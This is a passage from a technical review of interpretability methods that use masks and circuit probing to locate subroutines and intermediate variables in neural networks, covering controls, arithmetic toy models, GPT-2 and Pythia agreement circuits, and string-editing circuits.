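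The ablated trained and untrained networks differed in seven of the ten cases. The three exceptions are insideness and contact in the inside-contact networks, and number in the number-contact networks. None of these three ablations had a significant effect in the trained networks, so the control doesn't overturn any of the successes. For the verb ablation, trained and untrained networks clearly differed, but the effect in the trained networks was not significantly different from zero. This can happen because the untrained network deviates in the wrong direction. The effect of a convincing ablation should therefore differ from both zero and the control, as it does in six of the ten cases.

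The control also has a weakness that particularly affects the ResNet-50 comparison. An untrained network can't do the odd-one-out task, so it has no insideness or contact ability for an ablation to remove. Almost any incompetent network would be expected to perform at chance on both tests. The result does show that inverting a mask doesn't automatically produce a selective loss. But it doesn't show what would happen in a network that had learned the whole task in an entangled way, which is the case the test needs to distinguish from a modular one.

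The choice of settings also favours the trained networks. Lepori and colleagues searched for settings on the trained networks, then reused them on the random networks to keep the two conditions comparable.

A fairer control would repeat the search on the untrained networks and compare their best result with the best result from the trained networks. For the two architectures in the table, this would require 1,008 masks, covering 14 subroutines (counting singular and plural sentences separately), with three networks per subroutine and 24 settings per network. At an hour per mask, the search would take about 1,008 GPU-hours.

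### Whether masking changes a trained network's operation

Csordás and colleagues had earlier addressed the same worry with a check that needs no random network. After training masks on trained networks, they applied each mask to only about half of the network, either the layers near the input or those near the output. The other half kept all its weights. If masking had built a new function with its own internal codes, the unmasked half would probably receive signals it couldn't use.

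The check covered a transformer that translates commands, a small image classifier, and feedforward and recurrent networks for arithmetic. Accuracy fell only a little in every case except one, the large feedforward network for double addition when the mask covered its early layers. There it dropped much more, though it remained far above the chance level of one in 10,000. Csordás and colleagues suspect that this network combined several pathways and that the mask cut some of them off halfway. A smaller version, with four layers of 800 units, behaved like the rest.

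This is fairly direct evidence that the two halves still used compatible representations. A comparison would make it stronger, because no one knows how large a drop to expect from a mask that did create a new function. Applying half of a mask to the random networks of Zhou and colleagues would provide that comparison. The success of many of the odd-one-out masks in *Break It Down* is a different kind of evidence. Those masks covered only the last stage of a ResNet and were trained to work with the intact earlier stages, whereas Csordás and colleagues joined halves that had not been trained in that combination.

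Csordás and colleagues also give three reasons why masks on trained networks should be less likely to create new behavior than masks on random ones. First, training has tuned the subnetworks to one task, which probably leaves fewer that do something radically different. Second, the masks are trained on part of the original training data, so selecting weights that already do the job is the easiest way to score well. Third, the random networks of Zhou and colleagues did worse on harder tasks. The second reason seems the strongest, but it applies less well to *Break It Down*, because the insideness mask there has to ignore contact and the base model never had to judge insideness separately. The ImageNet result has weakened the third reason considerably.

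A mask search can also wrongly report separate weights where a network shares them. The copied-weights check described with the arithmetic experiments tests for this error, and the method did find the shared hidden weights. It found no sharing in the input and output layers because their identical weights were in different places, and the method measures only whether two functions use the same physical weights. Csordás and colleagues ran this check only on the feedforward network, because in an LSTM the two sums would have interfered with each other's stored state.

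### Masks with little room to learn

Another response is to restrict the mask until it can hardly learn anything. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) developed this idea for probing in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a network's internal representations to test whether they contain some property, such as a word's part of speech. A powerful classifier may learn the property on its own instead of detecting it in the representations. Cao and colleagues replaced the classifier with a mask over the network's weights, though they still trained a final layer to turn the network's output into labels. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* used this kind of mask in 2025.

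They compared a mask that kept or removed whole neurons with a classifier that had one hidden layer, on three tasks: labelling parts of speech, parsing the grammatical relations between words, and recognizing names. They trained both probes on a pretrained BERT, a BERT with its original word vectors but otherwise random weights, and a fully random BERT. A good probe should score high on the first network and low on the other two.

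| Task | Probe | Pretrained | Random weights, original word vectors | Fully random |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | Classifier | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing | Classifier | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | Classifier | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

The mask was better than the classifier at detecting what the network learned in pretraining. On parsing, the mask scored 32.6 points higher on the pretrained network than on the one with random weights and original word vectors, while the classifier scored 22.6 points higher. The gaps were 19.9 and 15.5 points for names, and 5.9 and 3.7 for parts of speech. The evidence that masks learn less on their own is more mixed. It is strong for names in the fully random network, but for parts of speech the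 mask scored higher than the classifier on both random networks. A score of 87.53 from random weights shows how much part-of-speech tagging depends on recognizing individual words.

Cao and colleagues then varied the number of bits needed to specify the mask. The BERT they used has 72 weight matrices of 768 × 768, so masking each weight separately would take about 42.5 million bits. Masking whole neurons takes 55,296 bits, and masking whole matrices takes 72. Even the 72-bit mask did well on parts of speech and parsing, whereas the classifier's accuracy dropped steeply at around 20,000 bits. These counts exclude the final layer, which is trained in both probes.

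A 72-bit mask could store the answers to only 36 four-way questions, so it can encode very little of a parser. If the masked network parses well, nearly all of that ability must lie in the pretrained weights and the final layer. But the mask can only delete whole matrices of 589,824 weights each. Deleting one would damage many abilities at once, so the mask is a poor tool for removing insideness while leaving contact intact.

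The masks also differed in their positions across layers. In the pretrained BERT, the weights for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, those for parsing were somewhat higher, and those for names were higher still. In the network with random weights, the masks were spread evenly across the layers. The masks on the pretrained network therefore followed a structure that only pretraining could have created, even though masks could reach some accuracy without it.

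### Controls for the two halves of the test

Most of the evidence for structural compositionality comes from the ablation. If a mask assembles an insideness detector from weights that the base model uses for other things, there is no particular reason to expect those weights to matter more for insideness than for contact, so removing them should harm both or neither. An invented detector is thus more likely to make the test miss a modular solution than find one that isn't there, because the ablation may remove the invented detector and leave the network's real one in place. This is another reason not to treat a failed ablation as proof of entanglement.

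Researchers need controls before they can treat a selective loss as a property of the trained network. Training masks on untrained networks, with a separate search for the best settings, shows how much of the result the mask search can produce by itself. Removing random weights from the trained network, matched to the subnetwork in number and layer, shows how much of the loss comes from damage of that size. Chang and Bergen used the random-removal control for their bigram subnetworks, as have studies of GPT-2. Neither control can reveal that a method fails to detect sharing between subtasks, so a study also needs at least one network in which the researchers already know what is shared, as in the copied-weights check.

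Researchers can also repeat the ablation with masks over neurons instead of weights, which reduces the number of choices in the mask from millions to thousands. If the ablation still hurts performance on insideness more than on contact, the result is much harder to attribute to the mask search. A negative result would be less informative, since the two subroutines may share neurons but use different weights.

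## Circuit probing for intermediate variables

*Break It Down* trained its masks on examples whose correct answer depended on only one subroutine. Researchers can build such examples for pictures of shapes, but rarely for a language model, whose next word depends on many things at once. They may still suspect that the model computes a particular intermediate variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduced circuit probing, which trains masks to find the neurons that compute a hypothesized variable of this kind.

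### A mask that sorts the outputs of one block

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input, called the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks that add updates to this stream. The attention block collects information from other positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network, processes each position separately. Circuit probing examines one block at a time. If some of its neurons compute whether a subject is singular, the update from those neurons alone should point in one direction for singular subjects and another for plural ones. The other neurons' contributions may obscure this pattern in the full update, so the method trains a mask to remove them.

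The mask keeps or removes whole neurons. Lepori and colleagues train it by continuous sparsification with a penalty on its size, as in *Break It Down*, but the loss no longer depends on the model's answer. They use the soft nearest-neighbours loss, which Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, define as

−(1/b) × Σᵢ log [ Σ(j ≠ i, yⱼ = yᵢ) e^(−d(vᵢ, vⱼ)/T) / Σ(k ≠ i) e^(−d(vᵢ, vₖ)/T) ]

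Here b is the number of examples in a batch, vᵢ is the masked block's output for example i, yᵢ is the value of the variable in that example, d is a distance and T is a temperature. If we pick a random neighbour for example i, with closer examples more likely to be picked, the fraction is the probability that the neighbour has the same value of the variable. The loss is therefore low when examples with the same value lie close together.

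Frosst and colleagues use squared distance for d. Circuit probing uses cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. It has no separate temperature, so T = 1. The formula in the circuit probing paper lacks the logarithm and the minus sign in the exponent. This is presumably a misprint, because the formula as printed would push examples with the same value apart, which contradicts the paper's description.

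In an invented example, four outputs have two entries each. The first entry depends on whether a noun is singular, and the second on whether it names a person.

| Noun | Full output | Only first entry kept | Only second entry kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| farmer | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| book | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (0, −3) |
| farmers | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| books | (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) | (0, −3) |
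| **Loss for singular or plural** | 1.91 | 0.24 | 2.24 |

In the full output, "farmer" is at a distance of 1.8 from "book", 0.2 from "farmers" and 2 from "books". The exponentials of the negated distances are 0.165, 0.819 and 0.135. The probability of picking "book", the only other singular noun, is therefore 0.165/1.119, or 0.148, and the loss is −log 0.148, or 1.91. The other nouns give the same loss by symmetry. Removing the second entry puts the two singular nouns at distance 0 from each other and at distance 2 from the plural ones. The probability rises to 0.787 and the loss falls to 0.24, the lowest possible value for four vectors in two equal groups. Mask training would therefore keep the first entry and drop the second.

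Lepori and colleagues then run two tests. For the one-nearest-neighbour test, they pick one random training output as a reference for each value of the variable, then give every new example the label of the closest reference. With "farmer" and "books" as references, the full outputs in the table would lead to "book" being mislabelled, because it is closer to "books" than to "farmer". The masked outputs would give the correct labels with any choice of references. The test is strict because a single reference would represent only one cluster, while the loss can also be low when each value forms several separate clusters, as Frosst and colleagues point out.

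The second test is ablation, in which Lepori and colleagues remove the circuit from its block and measure how the whole model's behaviour changes.

Unlike the masks of Cao and colleagues, circuit probing has no trained classifier on top, so it has less room to learn the variable from scratch. Lepori and colleagues also trained a linear layer instead of a mask, using a similar loss, and it did poorly in their arithmetic experiments, so the choice of loss doesn't explain circuit probing's results. Their software library, NeuroSurgeon, offers an experimental loss that links circuit probing with linear probing.

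### Other tests for an intermediate variable

A linear probe is a classifier that only takes weighted sums of a network's activations. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, which makes it more able to compute the variable on its own. Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the decoded information. Hewitt and Liang found that probes can score highly even on random control tasks, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes.

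Amnesic probing erases from the activations everything that a linear classifier could use to recover the variable, then runs the rest of the network. If the network's answers get worse, researchers infer that it was using the variable.

Causal abstraction starts from a causal graph, a diagram of how the inputs determine the intermediate variables, which then determine the answer. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the activations thought to hold a variable with those from another input, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the term "interchange intervention" for setting a variable to the value it has on another input.

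An interchange intervention is a stricter test than removing part of the network, because damage alone is unlikely to produce a specific new answer. But according to Lepori and colleagues, it requires a complete causal graph, which nobody can draw for predicting the next word of ordinary text. Its results can also be misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that some apparently causal results come from dormant pathways rather than the part of the activations researchers meant to test.

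### Squares or factors

Lepori and colleagues first tried circuit probing on a task small enough for all of these methods. They trained a one-layer transformer to take two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and 112 and return a² − b² modulo 113, the remainder after division by 113. Because a² − b² equals (a + b) × (a − b), the network could either square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. For a = 5 and b = 3, the first route gives 25 − 9 and the second 8 × 2, both 16. After training on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network answered the rest correctly, which it could have done by either route.

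The table shows results for the attention block. If the network computes a variable, the first three columns should be high and the last two should be low.

| Variable | Circuit probing accuracy | Linear probe accuracy | Successful swaps (causal abstraction) | Task accuracy after amnesic erasure | Task accuracy after circuit removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a² | 99% | 100% | 98% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
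| −b² | 99% | 100% | 99% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| a + b | 1% | 0% | 1% | 35.3% | 100% |
| a − b | 1% | 0% | 1% | 35.2% | 100% |

The network computes a² − b² by squaring a and b and then subtracting, not by multiplying a + b by a − b. The clearest evidence comes from swapping intermediate values inside the network. For example, replacing 5² with 7² while leaving b = 3 should change the answer from 16 to 40. Swaps of this kind succeeded almost every time for the squares and almost never for the sum or the difference. Further training also supports this, since the network learned to compute a² alone faster than a new network did but learned a + b more slowly.

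For a + b and a − b, circuit probing returned an empty circuit, so removing it had no effect. When no choice of neurons improves the clustering, the size penalty removes them all, and the empty circuit clearly shows that the search found nothing. The amnesic probing result was harder to interpret because erasing a + b lowered accuracy to 35.3%, even though a linear probe could not find a + b in the activations. The erasure must have damaged something else.

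Lepori and colleagues also tried counterfactual embeddings, which alter an activation until a probe decodes a different value from it. The linear probes always decoded the new value, but the network gave the answer predicted for that value only about 1% of the time. The swaps had shown that the network uses the squares, so the alterations probably exploited quirks of the probe instead of changing the variable.

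This experiment identifies an algorithm but doesn't show that the network computes the two squares with separate parameters. The circuits for a² and −b² each contain over 53% of the parameters, so they must overlap. Because the answer requires both squares, removing either circuit should reduce accuracy to chance, about 0.9%, whether or not the circuits are separate. Removing a random half of the block might have the same effect.

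### One shared variable and two separate ones

To test for modularity, Lepori and colleagues trained another one-layer transformer on two tasks. Its input contained three numbers, a, b and c, and a token indicating the task. Task 1 depends on a modulo 29 and b modulo 31, and Task 2 depends on a modulo 29 and c modulo 23. The tasks therefore share one variable, a modulo 29, and each has one of its own.

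For each task, circuit probes and linear probes both found the two variables that the task needs but not the third, which it ignores. Nonlinear probes found all three, an example of a probe computing a variable that the network doesn't compute.

Lepori and colleagues expected that removing the shared variable would ruin accuracy on both tasks, and that removing a task-specific variable would mainly hurt its own task. Before removing anything, they compared the two task-specific circuits. An attention block has one weight matrix that determines where each position gets information and what it passes on, and another that converts the collected information into an update to the residual stream. The circuits were mostly distinct in the first matrix but overlapped almost completely in the second, so they removed circuit weights only from the first. The table gives the resulting accuracies and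 those from amnesic probing.

| Variable removed | Task used to find it | Circuit removal: Task 1 | Circuit removal: Task 2 | Amnesic probing: Task 1 | Amnesic probing: Task 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared (a) | Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Shared (a) | Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Specific to Task 1 (b) | Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Specific to Task 2 (c) | Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

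The task-specific rows show a double dissociation, since each removal hurts performance on its own task more than on the other. Amnesic probing reduced performance on both tasks to almost nothing in every case, so it showed no such dissociation.

But the modularity is only partial. Removing b's circuit lowered accuracy on Task 2 by about two thirds, even though Task 2 doesn't use b, and removing c's circuit lowered accuracy on Task 1 by about half. These estimates assume that the intact model was about 93% accurate or better. The table doesn't include its accuracy, but swapping the variables gave the predicted answers at least 93% of the time.

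Restricting the test to the first attention matrix makes the block look more modular than it is. In a standard transformer of this size, that matrix holds three quarters of the attention weights, so the test covered most of the block. But the matrix that writes the block's result serves both tasks, and removing its shared neurons would probably have hurt both. Lepori and colleagues chose the matrix based on overlap rather than accuracy, which is better than picking the ablation with the best result. Still, their conclusion applies only to how the block gathers information, because the way it writes the result seems to be largely shared between the tasks.

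The shared variable provides some evidence of reuse. A circuit that Lepori and colleagues found using only Task 1 was also essential for Task 2, and vice versa. General damage could produce the same low scores, but task-specific removals from the same matrix left considerably more of the other task intact. Earlier networks failed to reuse an adder for two pairs of numbers with separate inputs. This is about the easiest case for reuse one could design, because *a* always arrives at the same position and in the same format, so the network never has to route it to a different module.

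### A square that forms before the network generalizes

Some networks fit their training examples early but start answering new ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² + b modulo 113, using a third of all possible pairs of a and b. Its accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for the first 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then quickly, and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500.

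Circuit probing for a² improved gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, so the circuit had largely formed before the sharp rise in accuracy. Linear and nonlinear probes, by contrast, could decode a² from the activations almost from the start. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of gradual circuit formation by reverse-engineering a network's entire algorithm, whereas circuit probing required only a guess about one variable.

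The task never requires b², so b² serves as a control. At the end of training, linear and nonlinear probes still decoded b² with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing reached 54.9%.

The linear probe could score perfectly even if the network never squared b. The model represents each of the 113 integers by a vector of 128 numbers. That many vectors in 128 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so a linear classifier can assign any labels to them. As long as the activations preserve which integer b is, a linear probe can learn its square as easily as a random code. The perfect score therefore shows only that the network can distinguish the integers.

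Circuit probing is a harder test to pass because integers with the same square have to produce similar outputs. Modulo 113, every square except 0 comes from two integers. For example, 2² is 4, and 111² is 12,321, which also leaves a remainder of 4. The one-nearest-neighbour test uses one reference vector for each of the 57 possible squares, so only 57 of the 113 integers supply a reference. A block that only identified each integer would get those 57 right and miss most of the others, scoring about 50%. Lepori and colleagues therefore treat 50% as chance, although a blind guess among 57 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. The circuit for b² scored 54.9%, so it did little more than identify integers.

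The early checkpoints also help address the concern that masks can create functions out of random weights. Circuit probing did not score well at the start of training, as it should have if a mask over this block could create a² from random weights. This suggests that masks over neurons, trained with this loss, have limited power to create a variable. The result may not carry over to language, because a binary variable such as singular or plural may be easier to create than a square.

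Amnesic probing failed on this task. Erasing a² reduced accuracy to nearly zero throughout training, as if the network had used it from the beginning. Erasing b² also reduced accuracy, though less by the end. Lepori and colleagues explain that both squares can be read from the identity of the integers, so erasing either one destroys the input itself. Causal abstraction, like circuit probing, showed that a² gradually became important and b² never did.

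### Agreement in GPT-2

The last experiment applies circuit probing to GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, two pretrained language models for which nobody has a complete causal graph. Lepori and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement and reflexive pronouns in sentences with one distractor noun, such as "the farmers that the taxi driver admires". They trained masks on the model's state at the last word before the verb or pronoun. The variable was whether the subject, or the noun the pronoun refers to, is singular or plural. Then they removed each circuit and checked whether the model still preferred "are" to "is" after a plural subject, or "themselves" to "herself" or "himself" after a plural noun.

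In GPT-2 Small, removing the circuit in the attention block of layer 6, in the middle of the network, caused the largest drop in performance for both kinds of agreement. As a control, Lepori and colleagues removed five random sets of neurons of the same size from outside the circuit, which did not hurt performance. The model also kept producing sensible words without the circuit. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", its most likely continuations originally included "were", "are" and "have". With the circuit removed, they included "was", "is" and "were", so the model still predicted verbs but no longer consistently matched them to the plural subject.

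Most attention blocks passed the one-nearest-neighbour test for number, but no other block showed the same pattern of damage as clearly as layer 6, so the information was available in more places than the model relied on. Linear probes helped even less in locating those places, because they could read number almost perfectly from the early layers onward. The accuracy of the MLP circuits rose in every layer after layer 6. Since an MLP can't look at other positions, this suggests that attention in layer 6 had brought the number of the earlier noun to the last word.

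The same removal also hurt agreement in sentences with two distractors, such as "the books by the architects next to the executives", so the circuit isn't tied to the exact sentence patterns used to find it. But the subject is the second word in all the subject-verb agreement examples that Lepori and colleagues print, with one distractor or two. A circuit that fetched the number of the second word would therefore pass both tests. This shortcut was also a possible confound in the sentence tasks in *Break It Down*. The reflexive sentences are better evidence of grammar because the second word can give the wrong answer. In "the mechanics thought the pilot hurt", the pronoun has to match "pilot", not "mechanics".

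The two circuits in layer 6 share few neurons, even though both concern grammatical number and lie in the same block. This makes a double dissociation plausible, but Lepori and colleagues report only the overlap, not how removing one circuit affects the other kind of agreement.

Another circuit probing experiment tested where GPT-2 first works out whether a noun is singular. The researchers trained masks at the distractor noun, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents", and found a circuit for that noun's grammatical number in the first MLPs. Removing this circuit reduced subject-verb agreement nearly to chance, even though the verb agrees with the other noun, "farmer". The model seems to reuse the same neurons to recognize number in both nouns. A transformer applies the same MLP at every position, so the architecture provides this kind of reuse without the network having to learn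 it.

In GPT-2 Medium, circuit probing found a circuit for reflexive pronouns in the attention block of layer 7, but no circuit whose removal substantially reduced subject-verb agreement. The largest effects were small drops at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that circuits generally need more components in larger models, which makes this explanation more likely. Removing the circuits from layers 7 and 18 together would test it directly.

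### The limits of removing a circuit

The unused variable b² shows that an ablation can mislead. When Lepori and colleagues removed the "circuit" for b² from the attention block, the network failed at its task, just as it did without the circuit for a². From the ablation alone, a researcher would conclude that the network depends on b². Lepori and colleagues reply that the low score on the one-nearest-neighbour test had already ruled this out, since those neurons did not compute b². They add that removing an arbitrary set of useful neurons can have any effect.

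This defence is reasonable, but it makes the interpretation of the ablation depend entirely on the first test. The size penalty also doesn't reliably produce an empty circuit when the network doesn't use the variable. The search for a + b found nothing to cluster, but the search for b² could lower the loss somewhat by keeping neurons that identify the integer b, which the network needs for its real task.

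*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about circuits found by other methods. The damage from removing a circuit was not enough to establish its quality, although the known circuits were far from random subnetworks. The random removals in GPT-2 show that the damage there was not due simply to the number of neurons removed, but those neurons could still be unusually important for many purposes.

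Even when a circuit does compute the variable, its neurons may also do other things. In interpreting the ablation, Lepori and colleagues assume that the circuit affects behaviour only through the variable. They admit that this is unlikely to be completely true, but hope that it is closer to true for small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated features, which blurs the boundaries of any circuit made of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes one neuron, from a circuit for subject-verb agreement, that responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Removing it would affect more than English verbs. Neurons with several functions may also be part of the reason removing the circuit for b damaged Task 2 in the two-task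 model.

The choice of neurons may also be partly arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* notes that a common sparsity penalty is known to select arbitrarily among features that carry the same information. Circuit probing also penalizes the number of neurons kept, so if ten neurons all respond to plural subjects, the mask may keep only two, and ablating those two would leave the other eight as backups.

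For these reasons a negative result proves little, and Lepori and colleagues say that the method cannot yet show that a real-world system lacks a computation. Several blocks may compute the variable together, or it may lie along a direction that mixes many neurons, as in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues. The variable may also influence the outputs without dominating them, and a useful computation doesn't have to sort its outputs into distinct groups. For example, Frosst and colleagues measured how strongly image classes mixed in the last block of a ResNet. After an initial drop, the mixing increased during training in every layer except the final one, probably because the earlier layers learned features that several classes share.

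### Whether later layers read the variable

A network can represent a variable, and the neurons around it can affect the output, without later layers using that variable. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this on a task with an explicit formula. A ten-layer transformer received a number N, a base B and a position D, and had to output the digit at position D of N in base B. The answer is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing gives about 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 gives the digit 15.

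Three networks averaged 99.83% on combinations of N and B that they had not seen. Linear probes could read the steps of the formula from the networks' activations. At the position of the input D, the probes recovered B^D perfectly and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit). Probes could already read many of these quantities from the untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

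Darade and Thorat then replaced the signals that the output positions received from the position of D with the corresponding signals from another input. If those signals contained the quotient, using signals from an input with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other input differed only in D, the answer changed to that input's answer in 99.84% of cases. This route therefore carried the value of D, not the quotient that the probes had found there. Consistent with this, a search for the connections that the task needs found that N, B and D reach the output along mostly separate paths and combine late. Darade and Thorat did not examine the steps of the final computation, so it might still follow the formula.

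The result confirms the criticism of linear probes in a second arithmetic task, and it also points to a possible problem with circuit probing. A circuit at the position of D might sort its outputs by the quotient, and removing that circuit might ruin the answer because the same neurons also pass on D. Both of circuit probing's tests would then succeed for a variable that the output doesn't receive from that position. Ruling this out requires changing the variable while keeping everything else the same.

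### Swapping a variable instead of removing it

Researchers can't use circuit probing to replace one circuit's contribution with the value it would have had for another input. Lepori and colleagues explain that this is because nobody knows how several circuits in one block combine to produce its single update.

Masks over features of the activations avoid this problem, because researchers can replace the value of each feature. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) breaks a language model's activations into components, then learns a sparse mask that picks out the components for one variable, such as the continent or language associated with a place. Researchers can then intervene on those components and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. This is a more direct test than ablation of whether the model uses the variable, but it doesn't identify the weights that compute the variable.

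Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, swapped grammatical number in Pythia-1B, an open language model with 16 layers. They scored neurons with gradients and then pruned by hand, which left a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head carries grammatical number to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb.

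In phrases such as "the key to the cabinet", the intact model gave the correct verb a log probability 3.48 higher on average than the wrong one, making it about 32 times as likely. When Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, the difference fell to 0.76, so the correct verb was only about twice as likely. They then inserted the circuit's activations from the matching phrase with "keys", which made the wrong verb about ten times as likely as the correct one, a difference of 2.29. This swap is much stronger evidence that the circuit carries grammatical number, because it made the model choose verbs as if the subject were plural, whereas many kinds of damage would bring the two verbs closer to equally likely, as averaging did. The swap required only pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, so a useful swap doesn't always need a causal graph of the whole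 task.

The circuit worked about as well on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, where the swap moved the model's preference 82% of the way to what it would be for the opposite number. The circuit is incomplete, since a second attention head also carries some of the number signal. Such a backup would fit the redundancy that Lepori and colleagues suspect in GPT-2 Medium. Yao and colleagues left the first MLP out of their circuit because removing it damaged the model in general. They think this MLP may be where the model first constructs a noun's number, which agrees with the early MLP circuits in GPT-2.

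Yao and colleagues also tracked agreement during training. Pythia-1B had learned it by step 2,000 of 143,000, but the mechanism kept changing. Two heads in the last layer carried grammatical number at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. At least half of the effect required 42 subject neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. None of ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. A circuit's location, such as layer 6 in GPT-2 Small, can therefore depend on the stage of training as well as the model.

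## String-editing operations that share and combine subnetworks

Most of the networks discussed so far had only two or three subroutines, too few to show whether similar subroutines share more of a network than dissimilar ones. Mondorf and colleagues trained a single transformer on ten string-editing operations and searched for a circuit for each. They then compared the circuits and joined pairs to see whether the combined circuits could do anything new.

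The operations come from PCFG SET, a dataset by Hupkes and colleagues in which each input names one or more operations and gives the strings to edit. The base model has about 58 million parameters, with a six-layer encoder that reads the input and a six-layer decoder that writes the output one symbol at a time. It trained on about 83,000 examples, including nested operations, and got 87.8% of the official test set right. To train the masks, Mondorf and colleagues generated 20,000 examples per operation, each using only that operation, sometimes several times.

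In this table, the first six operations edit the string A B C D, and the last four edit the pair "A B, C D". Accuracy is the share of outputs in which every symbol is right.

| Operation | Output | Base model accuracy | Activations kept | Circuit's faithfulness | Circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy | A B C D | 100% | 13% | 0.94 | 99% |
| Echo | A B C D D | 99.9% | 15% | 0.96 | 93% |
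| Repeat | A B C D A B C D | 94.3% | 20% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Reverse | D C B A | 98.9% | 16% | 0.96 | 96% |
| Swap | D B C A | 99.6% | 16% | 0.95 | 94% |
| Shift | B C D A | 99.2% | 16% | 0.95 | 95% |
| Append | A B C D | 84.8% | 34% | 0.90 | 75% |
| Prepend | C D A B | 83.2% | 39% | 0.93 | 73% |
| Remove first | C D | 97.5% | 28% | 0.99 | 97% |
| Remove second | A B | 99.9% | 16% | 0.92 | 92% |

### Masking activations instead of weights

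Each mask covers the numbers that the attention and feedforward blocks output. The model has 30 such blocks with 512 outputs each, so a mask has 15,360 entries instead of tens of millions. If z(x) is the list of activations for input x and z̄ is a list of fixed replacement values, the masked network uses

m ⊙ z(x) + (1 − m) ⊙ z̄

at every position in the string. All the weights stay in place. The mask therefore identifies which outputs matter for an operation, but not which weights produce them.

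In the main experiments, z̄ is each activation's average over examples of the operation in question. A circuit found this way contains the activations that need to vary within an operation, but may leave out some that identify the operation. For example, if an activation is always 5 when the input calls for copying and 0 otherwise, its average over copying examples is 5. The mask can drop it from the circuit, and the rest of the network will still receive the value that indicates copying.

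The faithfulness score compares the circuit's predicted probabilities p with the full model's q. With r as the average of p and q, it is

F = 1 − [KL(p‖r) + KL(q‖r)] / (2 log 2)

where KL(p‖r), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × log(p/r) over all possible symbols. F is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they never give probability to the same symbol. Scores in between can look better than they are. If the full model gives two symbols probabilities of 90% and 10% while the circuit gives them 50% each, F is still 0.85. The accuracies in the table are therefore a useful check, and they show that the repeat circuit, for example, loses 8 points compared with the full model.

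Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations, such as append and prepend, use more of the network, but much of the difference in circuit size could come from the size penalty on the masks. This penalty was ten times weaker for append and prepend than for the single-string operations. Weakening it by the same factor for repeat enlarged that circuit to 32% of the activations, close to append's 34%.

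### A check on networks with known circuits

Mondorf and colleagues tested the method on transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a model's weights, so the experimenter knows which neurons carry out the program. They compiled programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap, and the masks recovered every neuron in the true circuits. The echo program gave the right answer only 42% of the time, and its circuit reproduced this behaviour, as a faithful circuit should.

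The check gives some confidence in the search, but it covers only easy cases. The compiled networks handle strings of four symbols and have 15 to 74 activations per block. Each also contains only one operation, so the check doesn't test whether the method can distinguish two operations that share a circuit from two that don't.

### Circuits that can also copy

Three circuits could copy strings even though their masks were trained on other operations. The repeat circuit copied with 90% accuracy, the echo circuit with 83% and the swap circuit with 65%. The copy circuit scored 0% on echo and repeat. This asymmetry is consistent with copying being part of repeat and echo. The copy circuit scored 16% on swap and 10% on reverse, perhaps because some test examples apply these operations twice, which restores the original string.

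Among the two-string operations, the circuit for removing the first string scored 55% on removing the second, but the circuit for removing the second did not work for removing the first. The prepend circuit, the largest of the ten, scored 88% on removing the second string and 64% on append.

Averaging faithfulness over a whole output can exaggerate such transfer because many operations produce the same symbol at the same position. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap, which changes only the first and last symbols. When Mondorf and colleagues counted only the positions where the two correct outputs differ, the score fell to 0.01 because the circuit was still copying.

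### Overlap and transfer do not match

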